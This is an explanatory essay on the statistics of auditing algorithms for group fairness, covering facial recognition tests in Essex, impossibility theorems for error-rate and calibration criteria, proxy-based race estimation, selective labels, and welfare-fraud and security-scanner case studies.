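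### Two studies of the Essex system

In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past cameras that Essex Police was using live in Chelmsford. Because the researchers knew who was on the watchlist, they could count the people the system missed as well as its false alerts. At the force's threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. For every 100 Black people and 100 white people on the watchlist, it identified about 10 more of the Black people, and the higher rate for Black participants than for other ethnic groups was statistically significant.

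The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the same supplier's software on the recordings from its earlier street test. At the same threshold, the software correctly identified 89% of the volunteers.

| Group | Volunteers | Correctly identified | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 89.2% | 2.3 |
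| Asian men | 45 | 92.4% | 2.4 |
| Black women | 60 | 87.8% | 2.6 |
| Black men | 51 | 94.3% | 1.4 |
| White women | 82 | 88.8% | 2.2 |
| White men | 86 | 86.5% | 2.1 |

The standard error, here in percentage points, measures how much a figure would typically vary from one sample of volunteers to another. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the figure. The laboratory tested all six groups together and got a p-value of 0.15. If the groups had identical true rates, differences at least this large would occur 15% of the time, so the laboratory reported no significant difference.

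Sample size can't explain why only the Cambridge study found a difference, because it had fewer than half as many people as the laboratory's. The choice of comparison probably explains part of it. Cambridge compared Black participants with everyone else, while the laboratory used a joint test for any differences among six groups, which is less sensitive to a particular one. Black and white men differ by 7.8 points in the table, or about three standard errors. If these two groups had been picked in advance, a gap that large would have a p-value of about 0.002. But they are the highest and lowest of six groups, which form 15 possible pairs. Multiplying the p-value by 15 to allow for this gives about 0.04, which is borderline.

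The two gaps may also be more alike than they seem. The laboratory's rates were 90.8% for all Black volunteers and 87.6% for all white volunteers, a gap of about 3 points compared with Cambridge's 10. But there is less room for a large gap when a system identifies nearly everyone. The odds of identification (correct identifications divided by misses) were 1.4 times as high for the laboratory's Black volunteers as for its white ones. With rates of 58% and 48%, roughly what Cambridge found, the odds are 1.5 times as high.

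Conditions differed too. The laboratory's footage came from sunny days in 2022, and even then the rate varied significantly by day, from 84% to 93%. More Black volunteers came on the best day than on any other, so the conditions may explain some of their advantage. Essex's data ethics committee suggested asking both teams to work out together why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). Essex Police's public account, *Live Facial Recognition*, does not explain the difference.

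That account also states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications. This seems to conflict with the description of the Cambridge study in Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Four of the six people misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample, and the researchers thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If the error rates were equal, four or more of the six would be Black 3.8% of the time. Six people are very few, but the result is still some evidence of a disproportion.

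The laboratory found statistically significant differences in false alerts at thresholds of 50 and below. At 40, with a watchlist of 180,000, Black women set off a false alert on 10.2% of passes and white men on 0.35%. At 55 there were only seven false alerts, and the laboratory judged the system equitable because the differences were no longer significant. On that criterion, a system can pass because the test produced too few errors to analyse.

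Those seven false alerts came from only three people. The laboratory's averages imply that one Black woman set off five of them, and a Black man and an Asian man one each. Black people were 28% of the volunteers but set off six of the seven alerts. If the alerts were independent, that difference would be highly significant, with a p-value of about 0.002. Counting people instead of alerts gives two out of three and a p-value of 0.19. It is right to count people because someone who resembles a person on the watchlist will probably set off the alarm on every walk. The laboratory avoided the mistake of treating alerts as independent by calculating a rate for each volunteer and then averaging.

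### Many groups at once

Dividing a sample by several attributes at once quickly makes the groups small. Of the laboratory's 401 volunteers, 377 were in the six groups above. Dividing those groups again by its four age bands would give 24 groups of about 16 people each and raise the number of pairs of groups that could be compared from 15 to 276. An evaluator who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one significant result even if no real differences exist.

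The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. The laboratory did not apply it, noting that stricter criteria make real differences easier to miss. At a threshold of 40, it reported a significant ethnic difference in correct identifications (p = 0.043). It ran four tests on correct identifications at that threshold, so the corrected limit would be 0.0125 and the result would not pass. The ethnic difference in false alerts at the same threshold (p < 0.001) would still pass easily.

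*Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates* (Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues, 2023) handles many groups by putting a single margin of error around the overall rate. It uses a bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the data. Each new sample is the same size as the original and is made up of people picked from it at random, with repeats allowed. All of a person's attempts stay together, which accounts for one person causing several errors. For each new sample, the method recalculates every group's error rate and records the largest change in any group. After thousands of repetitions, it takes a high percentile of these largest changes as the margin and flags any group whose rate falls outside it.

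In simulations with 400 people, ten attempts each and an overall error rate of 2.5%, the margin was 1.8 percentage points for three groups and 3.0 for six. So with six groups, a group's error rate would have to exceed 5.5%, more than double the average, to stand out. Tripling the sample to 1,200 people cut the margin for six groups to 1.6 points. On real mugshots of 13,160 people, the margin was 0.9 points, and the method flagged women and white people as having unusually high false non-match rates.

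A bootstrap assumes that the people in the sample are independent and represent the population, though it assumes nothing about the shape of the data. It also fails when a group has no errors, because every new sample will have none either and the interval will have zero width. Ordinary standard errors have the same flaw. The laboratory lists white women's false alert rate at the 55 threshold as 0.00% with a standard error of 0.00%, as if it were known exactly. There were 82 white women, so by the rule of three, the true rate for white women under the same conditions could be as high as 3.7%.

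Another approach is to let small groups borrow information from larger ones. A multilevel model estimates each group's rate as a weighted average,

estimate = *w* × (group's own rate) + (1 − *w*) × (overall rate), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*).

Here *n* is the group's size, σ² is the variance between individuals and τ² is the variance between groups' true rates, which the model estimates from all the groups. Suppose the overall error rate is 10% and groups' true rates typically differ from it by 3 points. If a group of 20 people has 5 errors, its own rate is 25%, but *w* is about 0.17, so the estimate is 12.5%. For a group of 2,000 with the same 25% rate, *w* is 0.95 and the estimate is 24.3%.

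This prevents many false alarms about small groups, but it assumes that the groups are broadly alike, so it will understate the problem if a small group is treated much worse. More elaborate models estimate the rate for Black women, say, partly from the rates for Black people and for women. They work well if the effects of race and gender roughly add up. In *Gender Shades*, adding the separate effects of gender and skin type would predict an error rate of about 17% for darker-skinned women on Microsoft's system, but the actual rate was 20.8%. If the test had included only a few darker-skinned women, such a model would have pulled the estimate towards 17%.

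### Guessing who belongs to which group

All these methods require data on each person's group. Lenders, insurers and websites often don't have it, and many of them guess race from names and addresses. A common method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with census figures on the race of people with a given surname and adjusts them for the person's neighbourhood. Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% white, and a neighbourhood is home to 3% of the country's Black people and 1% of its white people. The probability that someone with that surname living there is Black is 0.4 × 0.03 / (0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.01), or 67%. The method assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to neighbourhood.

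Wrong guesses mix the groups together, which usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose a system has a false positive rate of 12% for Black people and 4% for white people. An evaluator guesses the race of 2,000 true negatives and labels 1,000 of them Black and 1,000 white. In fact, 30% of those labelled Black are white, and 10% of those labelled white are Black. The measured rates are then 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 4% = 9.6% and 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.8%. The gap has shrunk from 8 points to 4.8. In general,

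measured gap = true gap × (1 − *a* − *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the shares of wrong guesses in the two labelled groups, here 0.1 and 0.3.

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, prove a matching limit: the error in the measured gap is at most the true gap times (*a* + *b*). When they guessed race from surnames in the COMPAS data, models with true disparities above 0.10 appeared to have disparities of only 0.02, and the less fair of two types of model looked like the fairer one.

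An evaluator who knows *a* and *b* can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 1 − *a* − *b*. If a smaller survey with self-reported race shows only that *a* + *b* is between 0.3 and 0.5, the true gap in the example is between 6.9 and 9.6 points, ignoring sampling error. The survey has to represent the people in the evaluation, since surnames predict race better in some places than in others.

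The formula also requires that, among people of the same race, wrong guesses about race are unrelated to the system's errors. This often fails when the guess depends on address. Suppose Black and white people both have a false positive rate of 10%. Half of Black people live in mostly Black neighbourhoods and have a rate of 15%, and the other half live elsewhere and have a rate of 5%. If the method classifies the first half as Black and the second half as white, the estimated rate will be 15% for Black people and slightly under 10% for white people, a gap of more than 5 points when the true rates are equal.

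Without that assumption, the range of possible gaps can be very wide. In the example with 2,000 people, the evaluator sees 96 false positives among those labelled Black and 48 among those labelled white. If all 144 were really Black, the false positive rate would be 18% for Black people and zero for white people. If all 144 were really white, it would be zero for Black people and 12% for white people. Even if the evaluator knew exactly how often the guesses are wrong, they still couldn't tell which group has the higher rate.

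Zhu and colleagues estimate the guessing errors without asking anyone's race. They combine three separate methods of guessing race and calculate the methods' error rates from how often they agree. The guesses can be poor, with accuracy as low as 69% in the COMPAS experiment, which the researchers see as an advantage for privacy. But each method has to be informative, and the three methods' mistakes must be unrelated among people of the same race who got the same output from the system. Three methods that all rely on surnames would probably fail this second condition, because an unusual surname would cause errors in all three.

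## What does a gap between groups mean when the labels are right?

Suppose every label is correct, everyone has reported their own group, and each group has a million people, so chance explains almost none of any gap in error rates. The gap is then real, but error rates, whether equal or not, may not show whether the system is fair.

Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. A hypothetical test detects 80% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 5% of people without it, in both group A and group B. The disease affects 10% of group A and 30% of group B.

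| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 100 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 45 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 80 / 125 = 64% | 240 / 275 = 87% |

A flag is wrong 36% of the time in group A and 13% of the time in group B, although the test has the same error rates in both groups. To raise the positive predictive value (PPV) in group A to 87% while still detecting 80% of cases, the test would have to produce about 12 wrong flags instead of 45. That is a false positive rate of 1.3%, so a healthy person in group B would be almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a healthy person in group A.

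The argument over COMPAS had the same structure. ProPublica called the tool biased because its false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) compares the false positive rate to the share of innocent people who are in jail, and Northpointe's measure to the share of people in jail who are innocent. White defendants did slightly worse on Northpointe's measure, with 41% of their flags wrong, compared with 37% for Black defendants.

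### What the impossibility results prove

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the conflict is unavoidable. Writing *p* for the base rate, she rearranged the formula for the PPV to give

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate but different base rates, only the first factor on the right differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. This holds for any tool except, as *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out, one that never produces a false positive.

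Chouldechova also calculated that giving Black defendants the same false positive rate as white ones, while keeping the PPVs equal, would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to around 70%. The tradeoff is much smaller if the PPVs can differ. If COMPAS had had the same error rates for Black defendants as for white ones, its flags would have been right 70% of the time for Black defendants and 59% of the time for white ones. She thinks accepting unequal PPVs may be the best choice in some cases.

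Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% are truly positive, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: true positives have the same average score in both groups.
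- Balance for the negative class: true negatives have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. To see why, let *x* be the average score of true negatives and *y* the average score of true positives, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, and therefore *x* / (1 − *y*) = *p* / (1 − *p*).

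The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same. The only exception is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means perfect prediction. With base rates of 10% and 30% and an average score of 5% for actual negatives in both groups, actual positives would average 55% in the first group and 88% in the second.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions, even approximately, only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their theorem applies to both human judges and algorithms, and they took no position on which condition to give up.

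Philosophers have since looked for weaker versions of calibration that might avoid the conflict. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that one such version, which requires only that the gap in average scores match the gap in base rates, also conflicts with equal error rates. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) identifies a different condition, Spanning, that can hold together with equal error rates.

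### Infra-marginality

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates can be a poor guide to fairness even when groups have equal base rates. A decision-maker who holds two groups to the same risk threshold treats people at the margin, right at that threshold, the same way in both groups. An error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so it also depends on how risk is spread within each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

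For example, suppose a clinic knows every patient's exact risk of a disease and scans everyone whose risk is above 20%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk patients | 500 at 10% | 800 at 5% |
| Higher-risk patients | 500 at 30% | 200 at 80% |
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 200 |
| False positive rate | 350 / 800 = 44% | 40 / 800 = 5% |
| False negative rate | 50 / 200 = 25% | 40 / 200 = 20% |

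Both groups have the same base rate, threshold and quality of risk estimates, yet the false positive rate is nearly nine times as high in group A. The clinic could lower that rate to 5% by scanning only 57 of the 500 higher-risk patients in group A, chosen at random, but it would then find about 17 of the group's 200 cases instead of 150.

The example also shows a limit of the argument, because the risks in group B may be so much clearer for a reason the clinic can fix. If the clinic relies on a blood marker that works well for group B and badly for group A, the gap in false positives results from the marker, and a better one would help group A.

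Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that the spread of risk depends on the information available, but they doubt that worse information about Black defendants explains the gap in Broward County. They built a model of violent re-arrest from the COMPAS data and measured how often it ranked a random person with a new violent arrest above a random person without one. It did so 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants. They also showed that a false positive rate can fall because predictions get worse. When they deliberately discarded information about Black defendants, the two groups' false positive rates became equal only once the 76% had fallen to 57%, where guessing would give 50%.

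A drop in a group's false positive rate can be a sign of worse treatment. Suppose that 1,000 Black defendants would not reoffend and a court detains 300 of them. Prosecutors then start charging Black people with minor drug offences, which brings in 500 more defendants who would not reoffend, and the court releases all 500. The false positive rate drops from 30% to 20%, though nobody is better off and 500 more people have been arrested.

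An expanded version of the paper by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) applies the argument to diabetes screening. In a sample of about 15,000 American adults, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had diabetes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues find that if doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, as one medical study recommends, they will screen 79% of the Asian Americans who don't have diabetes and 67% of the white Americans who don't. They also prove that for almost every possible set of risk distributions, the policy that is best for each patient gives the groups unequal false positive rates.

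At the same threshold, *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives false negative rates of 1.7% for white patients and under 0.1% for Asian patients. Doctors could make both rates 0.7% by screening white patients whose risk is above 0.9% and Asian patients whose risk is above 2.5%. A white patient with a 1% risk would then get a blood test and an Asian patient with a 2% risk would not, which seems bad for both of them.

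A company can't prove that its scores are fair by showing that they are calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and scores everyone by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white people in the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still use the scores to turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas.

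### Tracing a gap to its causes

Pfohl and colleagues classify the possible sources of a gap between groups by causal structure. The features may cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease, or the outcome may cause the features, as an infection causes a fever. The examples below illustrate their four simple settings.

| Setting | What differs between groups | Example | What accounts for the gap if the model isn't told the group |
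|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common the features are | One group smokes more | The features |
| Outcome shift | The risk that goes with the same features | Equal smoking, but one group breathes dirtier air | Neither features nor outcome alone |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | One group has more infections, with the same symptoms | The outcome |
| Presentation shift | The features that go with the same outcome | Equal infection rates, but different symptoms | Neither features nor outcome alone |

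Two further settings combine the first pair and the second pair. Others add selection, where the chance of entering the data depends on the features, the outcome or the group. The researchers attribute the differences to unobserved factors that are more common in one group, such as the dirtier air in the example, rather than to group membership itself.

Even the best possible predictor, one that gives the exact risk implied by its information, does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of these settings. A group's average performance depends on its mix of easy and hard cases, and the mix usually differs between groups.

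The disease test at the start of this section is a case of label shift. In such a case, a model that doesn't use group membership as an input will have equal error rates across groups, but adding that input makes them unequal. Pfohl and colleagues simulated label shift with two groups in which 50% and 10% of people were truly positive. Apart from group membership, the only feature followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for people who were truly positive and −1 for those who were truly negative. We can use these settings to calculate how ideal models would perform at a risk threshold of 50%.

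| | Group with a 50% base rate | Group with a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not told the group: false negative rate | 28% | 28% |
| Not told the group: false positive rate | 8% | 8% |
| Not told the group: accuracy | 82% | 90% |
| Told the group: false negative rate | 16% | 54% |
| Told the group: false positive rate | 16% | 2% |
| Told the group: accuracy | 84% | 93% |

Knowing the group makes the model more accurate for both groups and makes their error rates very unequal. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is. A threshold of 50% suits a decision in which a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is much worse, as with a serious disease, the threshold should be lower, and the model would miss fewer people in both groups.

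The researchers ran each simulation with 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases. Adding group membership as an input generally improved the model's predictions, except under covariate shift, where the features already contain everything relevant, or when the features reveal the group. Even when predictions improved, a lower false negative rate often came with a higher false positive rate, or the reverse.

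Pfohl and colleagues use weighted evaluation to find out how much of a gap a known difference between groups explains. Suppose a model's error rate across the whole population is 5% for people under 60 and 20% for older people. The population is 80% under 60, so the overall error rate is 8%. In group B, only 40% are under 60. The evaluator gives older people more weight to match group B's age mix, which raises the overall error rate to 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%. If group B's actual error rate is 14%, its age mix accounts for the whole difference from the average. If it is 17%, age leaves three percentage points unexplained.

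The same method can control for other features, the true outcome, or the model's own score. Controlling for the score tests whether people with the same score have the same risk in every group. A model that fails this test is miscalibrated for at least one group.

Weighting can hide a bad model, though. Suppose the model does poorly on older people because the developers collected too little data on them. Controlling for age makes group B's gap disappear, even though better data might also have closed it. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend publishing weighted results alongside the unweighted ones.

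They also tried the method on California census survey records, using about 950,000 people for a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 and 730,000 for one that predicted whether someone had public health insurance. In the income data, 50% of white people and 20% of Hispanic people earned more than $50,000. Features such as education, occupation and working hours explained more of the performance gaps for income than for insurance. Adding race or ethnicity to the insurance model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the other features did not capture all the relevant differences.

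Pfohl and colleagues assume throughout that accurate prediction for every group serves fairness. Critics of the infra-marginality argument dispute this assumption.

### Unequal errors as harms

A critic can accept this arithmetic and still object on behalf of the people who are harmed by the errors. As Kleinberg and colleagues put it, the true negatives in the group with higher scores "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

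Chouldechova's paper gives a way to measure the harm. Suppose a high-risk label adds a year to a sentence. Among people who don't reoffend, the gap in average sentences is then 12 months times the gap in false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures, and setting aside that re-arrest is a flawed measure of reoffending, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who did not. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants would serve 2.4 months more. These differences in sentences would remain even if the distribution of risk explained the gaps in error rates.

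These errors occur because the court's information is incomplete, and someone has to bear the consequences. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and 0.76 among white defendants, so its mistakes tended to hurt Black defendants and favour white ones. Hellman argues that such a difference is not unfair in itself but is a reason to suspect unfairness, and that more accurate algorithms would reduce the problem.

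The philosopher Fabian Beigang supports that qualification with an example discussed in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024). The same trial system convicts innocent Muslims more often than innocent Christians in one county, and less often in another. If unequal error rates were enough to make a system biased, this one would be biased against both religions. I don't think this defeats the critics, because they can say each group has a complaint in the county where its innocent members are convicted more often.

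### Adjusting for differences

The strongest disagreement is about adjustment. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying. In both groups, high earners repay 90% of the time and low earners 70%. Group A has 800 high earners and 200 low earners, and group B has 400 high earners and 600 low earners.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 720 + 140 = 860 | 360 + 420 = 780 |
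| Of those, refused | 140 (16%) | 420 (54%) |
| Gap after adjusting for income | none | none |

The bank treats people with the same income identically, and its risk estimates are correct. But among people who would repay, those in group B are more than three times as likely to be refused as those in group A. If employers have kept group B in badly paid jobs, the difference in income is the injustice, and adjusting for income removes it from the results.

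Ferrara warns of the opposite mistake, in which an auditor who makes no adjustment blames a model for a gap between men and women that comes from a legitimate feature such as education. Correcting that gap could make the model less useful. Whether education is legitimate depends on the job and on why some people have it and others don't, and an auditor can't determine that from the data.

With real data it is often unclear how much to adjust. Among COMPAS defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.72. The adjusted ratio leaves out part of the unfairness if heavier policing produced some of the recorded prior offences, but it may overstate the unfairness if the adjustment omits other legitimate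 predictors of reoffending.

### Where the two sides part

Corbett-Davies and Goel compare people with the same risk, since risk is all that a bank or judge can know when deciding. Their critics instead compare people with the same true outcome, such as everyone who would have repaid. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* suggests that predictive value tends to matter more to decision-makers, and error rates more to applicants.

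They also disagree about who is responsible for addressing past injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination produced differences in reoffending rates, but they think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for identifying those differences accurately. They leave it to policymakers to debate how to reduce them. A critic would reply that a bank does further harm when it refuses a loan to someone employers have already underpaid.

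Part of the disagreement is about facts. The case for a single threshold depends on the assumption that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that separate thresholds might be justified if detention harms Black defendants more than white ones, and that different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. Researchers could investigate both possibilities, but they would need evidence beyond error rates.

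In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher proposes treating measures like these as evidence about fairness instead of as conditions that a fair system must meet. On that view, the bank's 54% is a good reason to look into how group B came to have low incomes and whether a fuller credit check could identify the 420 people who would repay. A real bank would have trouble calculating the 54%, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

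## What can be known when only flagged people are checked?

When only flagged people are checked, some error rates are more uncertain than others. At a weapons scanner, for example, guards can estimate the false positive rate quite closely but learn very little about the false negative rate.

Suppose a scanner screens 10,000 people from each of two groups, and 100 in each group are carrying a weapon. The guards search only those who set off the alarm.

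| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 280 | 550 |
| Weapons found | 80 | 50 |
| False alarms | 200 | 500 |
| No alarm and no search | 9,720 | 9,450 |
| Weapons missed | 20 | 50 |

The guards know every number here except the last row. If *m* is the number of weapons missed in group A, then

false positive rate = 200 / (9,920 − *m*), and false negative rate = *m* / (80 + *m*).

The value of *m* has little effect on the result of the first formula, where it is a small correction to a large number, but it almost entirely determines the result of the second. The table below gives the rates for three possible values of *m* in each group. The second row shows the true rates, and the third shows what the rates would be if 5% of each group had been carrying weapons.

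| Weapons missed (A, B) | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20, 50 | 2.0% | 5.1% | 20% | 50% |
| 420, 450 | 2.1% | 5.3% | 84% | 90% |

The false positive rate changes little across the rows, and in every row it is about 2.5 times as high in group B as in group A. The false negative rate could have almost any value. The guards can't tell which group has the higher false negative rate, since the scanner might have missed 420 weapons in group A and none in group B.

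When weapons are rare, guards can narrow down the false positive rate without search results. If they know only the number of alarms and that at most 1% of each group carries a weapon, the rate must be between 1.8% and 2.8% in group A and between 4.5% and 5.6% in group B. But if as many as 5% might be carrying weapons, the two ranges overlap.

If the error rates are calculated only among people the guards searched, the false negative rate is zero in both groups, because all of those people set off the alarm and so none of them is a miss. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove the equivalent result for loans in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. A bank observes repayment only for people it accepted, so if it looks only at those people, the gap between groups in how often it accepts good borrowers is always zero.

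Medical researchers call this kind of distortion verification bias. It arises whenever a test's result affects who gets the definitive check, even if some people with a negative result get it too. Suppose the guards also search a random tenth of the people in group B who didn't set off the alarm, and find 5 of the 50 missed weapons. Adding these to the 50 they had already found gives a false negative rate of 5/55, or 9%. But each of the 5 stands for ten people, so the correct rate is 50/100, or 50%.

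### Comparing hit rates

Police forces and welfare agencies often know their hit rate, the share of searches or investigations that find something. For the scanner's alarms, the hit rate is the positive predictive value. It is 29% in group A and 9% in group B, which looks like evidence that the scanner flags people in group B on weaker grounds.

In this example it does, but a scanner with the same error rates for both groups could produce the same hit rates. If its false positive rate was 2% and its false negative rate was 20% in both groups, but only 25 people in group B were carrying weapons, it would find 20 weapons there and raise about 200 false alarms. The hit rate would again be 9%. Groups with equal hit rates can also have different error rates. If the scanner found 80 weapons in 280 alarms in each group but missed 20 in one and 400 in the other, the hit rates would be the same, but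 the false negative rates would be 20% and 83%. A hit rate is an average over everyone searched, so infra-marginality affects it too.

In a real case from Sweden, hit rates and false positive rates pointed in opposite directions. The Social Insurance Agency used a model to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming benefits for staying home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analysed 6,129 investigations from 2017, 5,082 selected by the model and 1,047 chosen at random by the agency. Among people the model flagged, investigators found mistakes 1.2 times as often for those with a foreign background as for those with a Swedish one. Judged by hit rates, the model was harder on people with a Swedish background. But among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as those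 with a Swedish one.

The random cases showed that women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often. If half of the random cases were women and a fifth contained mistakes, the margin of error on the difference between women and men would be about 5 percentage points. A small difference could have gone unnoticed, but it wouldn't explain a ratio of 1.5.

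The agency did not dispute the analysis, but argued that wrongful selection is no disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency stopped using the system in 2025, during an inspection by the data protection authority, and said it wanted to assess whether the system complied with the EU's AI regulation.

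### Airports and the New York subway

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screened about 1.6 million airline passengers a day from 2019 to 2021. When one of its body scanners detects a possible threat, it shows the officer where on the body to look, and the officer may pat the passenger down. Very few passengers carry weapons, so the TSA could closely estimate each group's false alarm rate by dividing the number of alarms in the group by the number of passengers.

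The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Aviation Security* (2022) that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) did not collect data across all airports on how many alarms its scanners raised, how many pat-downs its officers performed, or who received them. The TSA cited limited resources, privacy and doubts about data reliability.

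GAO relied on interviews instead. In all 12 discussion groups it held at four airports, officers said the scanners often raised alarms for transgender passengers, passengers with religious headwear or passengers with coarse hair. Part of the problem was that the officer pressed a pink or blue button before each scan, according to the passenger's apparent gender, and the software could then register a transgender passenger's body as a threat in the groin or chest. A representative of the Sikh Coalition had told Congress that a turban virtually guarantees additional screening. These accounts are good evidence that the scanners cause trouble for particular people, but they don't provide rates, and GAO cautioned that its interviews don't represent all airports.

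By June 2023 the TSA had installed new scanner software that needs no gender button. A later update to GAO's *Aviation Security* reports that about 27% of passengers at some 20 airports received a pat-down with the new software, compared with about 52% in fiscal year 2022. The average rate fell substantially, but the gap between groups could have grown. Suppose 5% of passengers wear headwear that leads to a pat-down 90% of the time with either version of the software. The two averages would then mean that the rate for everyone else fell from 50% to 24%. Passengers with headwear would have gone from being 1.8 times as likely as others to receive a pat-down to 3.8 times as likely.

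At a sample of airports, the TSA also began recording the cause of any additional screening and whether the passenger wore a head covering or used a wheelchair. GAO's *Transportation Security Administration*, a 2026 list of ten open recommendations to the agency, includes none from the discrimination report. The list doesn't describe what the TSA did to close that report's recommendations.

New York's police tested Evolv weapons scanners at 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that 2,749 scans over 30 days produced 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns. The police divided 118 by 2,749 to get a rate of 4.29%, which is almost exactly the false positive rate if few riders carried weapons. An article from Roosevelt House, a public policy institute at Hunter College, instead gave a "false positive rate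 of 90%". That figure is the share of alarms that were false (118 of 130), so it doesn't contradict the police's figure.

The missing information matters more than the choice of denominator. The police would not say whether the knives were illegal or were tools that riders may carry. If all 12 were legal, every alarm was false. The police also did not report how many riders refused a scan, and people with weapons have the most reason to refuse. The absence of guns could mean that nobody scanned had one or that the scanners missed them all. The figures can't be used to tell which, because 2,619 of the scans led to no alarm.

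The published totals don't separate riders by race or sex either. Breaking down the false alarms by group would have taken fairly little work, since officers would only have had to record the apparent group of everyone they scanned. If 40% of the scans were of Black riders, 118 false alarms would have been enough to estimate the difference between their false positive rate and everyone else's to within about 1.6 percentage points.

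### When past searches supply the data

Selective labels also affect models that learn from earlier decisions. Suppose two groups each file 10,000 claims, and 5% of the claims in each group are fraudulent. Caseworkers check a random 10% of claims from group A and 20% from group B, and find 50 frauds in group A and 100 in group B. If a developer treats every unchecked claim as honest, fraud looks twice as common in group B. A model trained on these records will send more investigators to group B, where they will find more fraud and appear to confirm the pattern.

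Using only the checked claims would solve the problem here, because the checks were random. But caseworkers normally choose whom to check. If they investigate people in group A only when the evidence is strong, and people in group B on a hunch, fraud will look more common in group A among the checked claims. The bias can go in either direction, and a test on records from the same source will have the same bias.

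Amsterdam tried hard to avoid this. In 2019 it began developing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics that excluded gender, nationality and age. The city consulted outside experts and, unusually, measured the bias of its own caseworkers for comparison. It also gave journalists the model and ran their tests on its own data.

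Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
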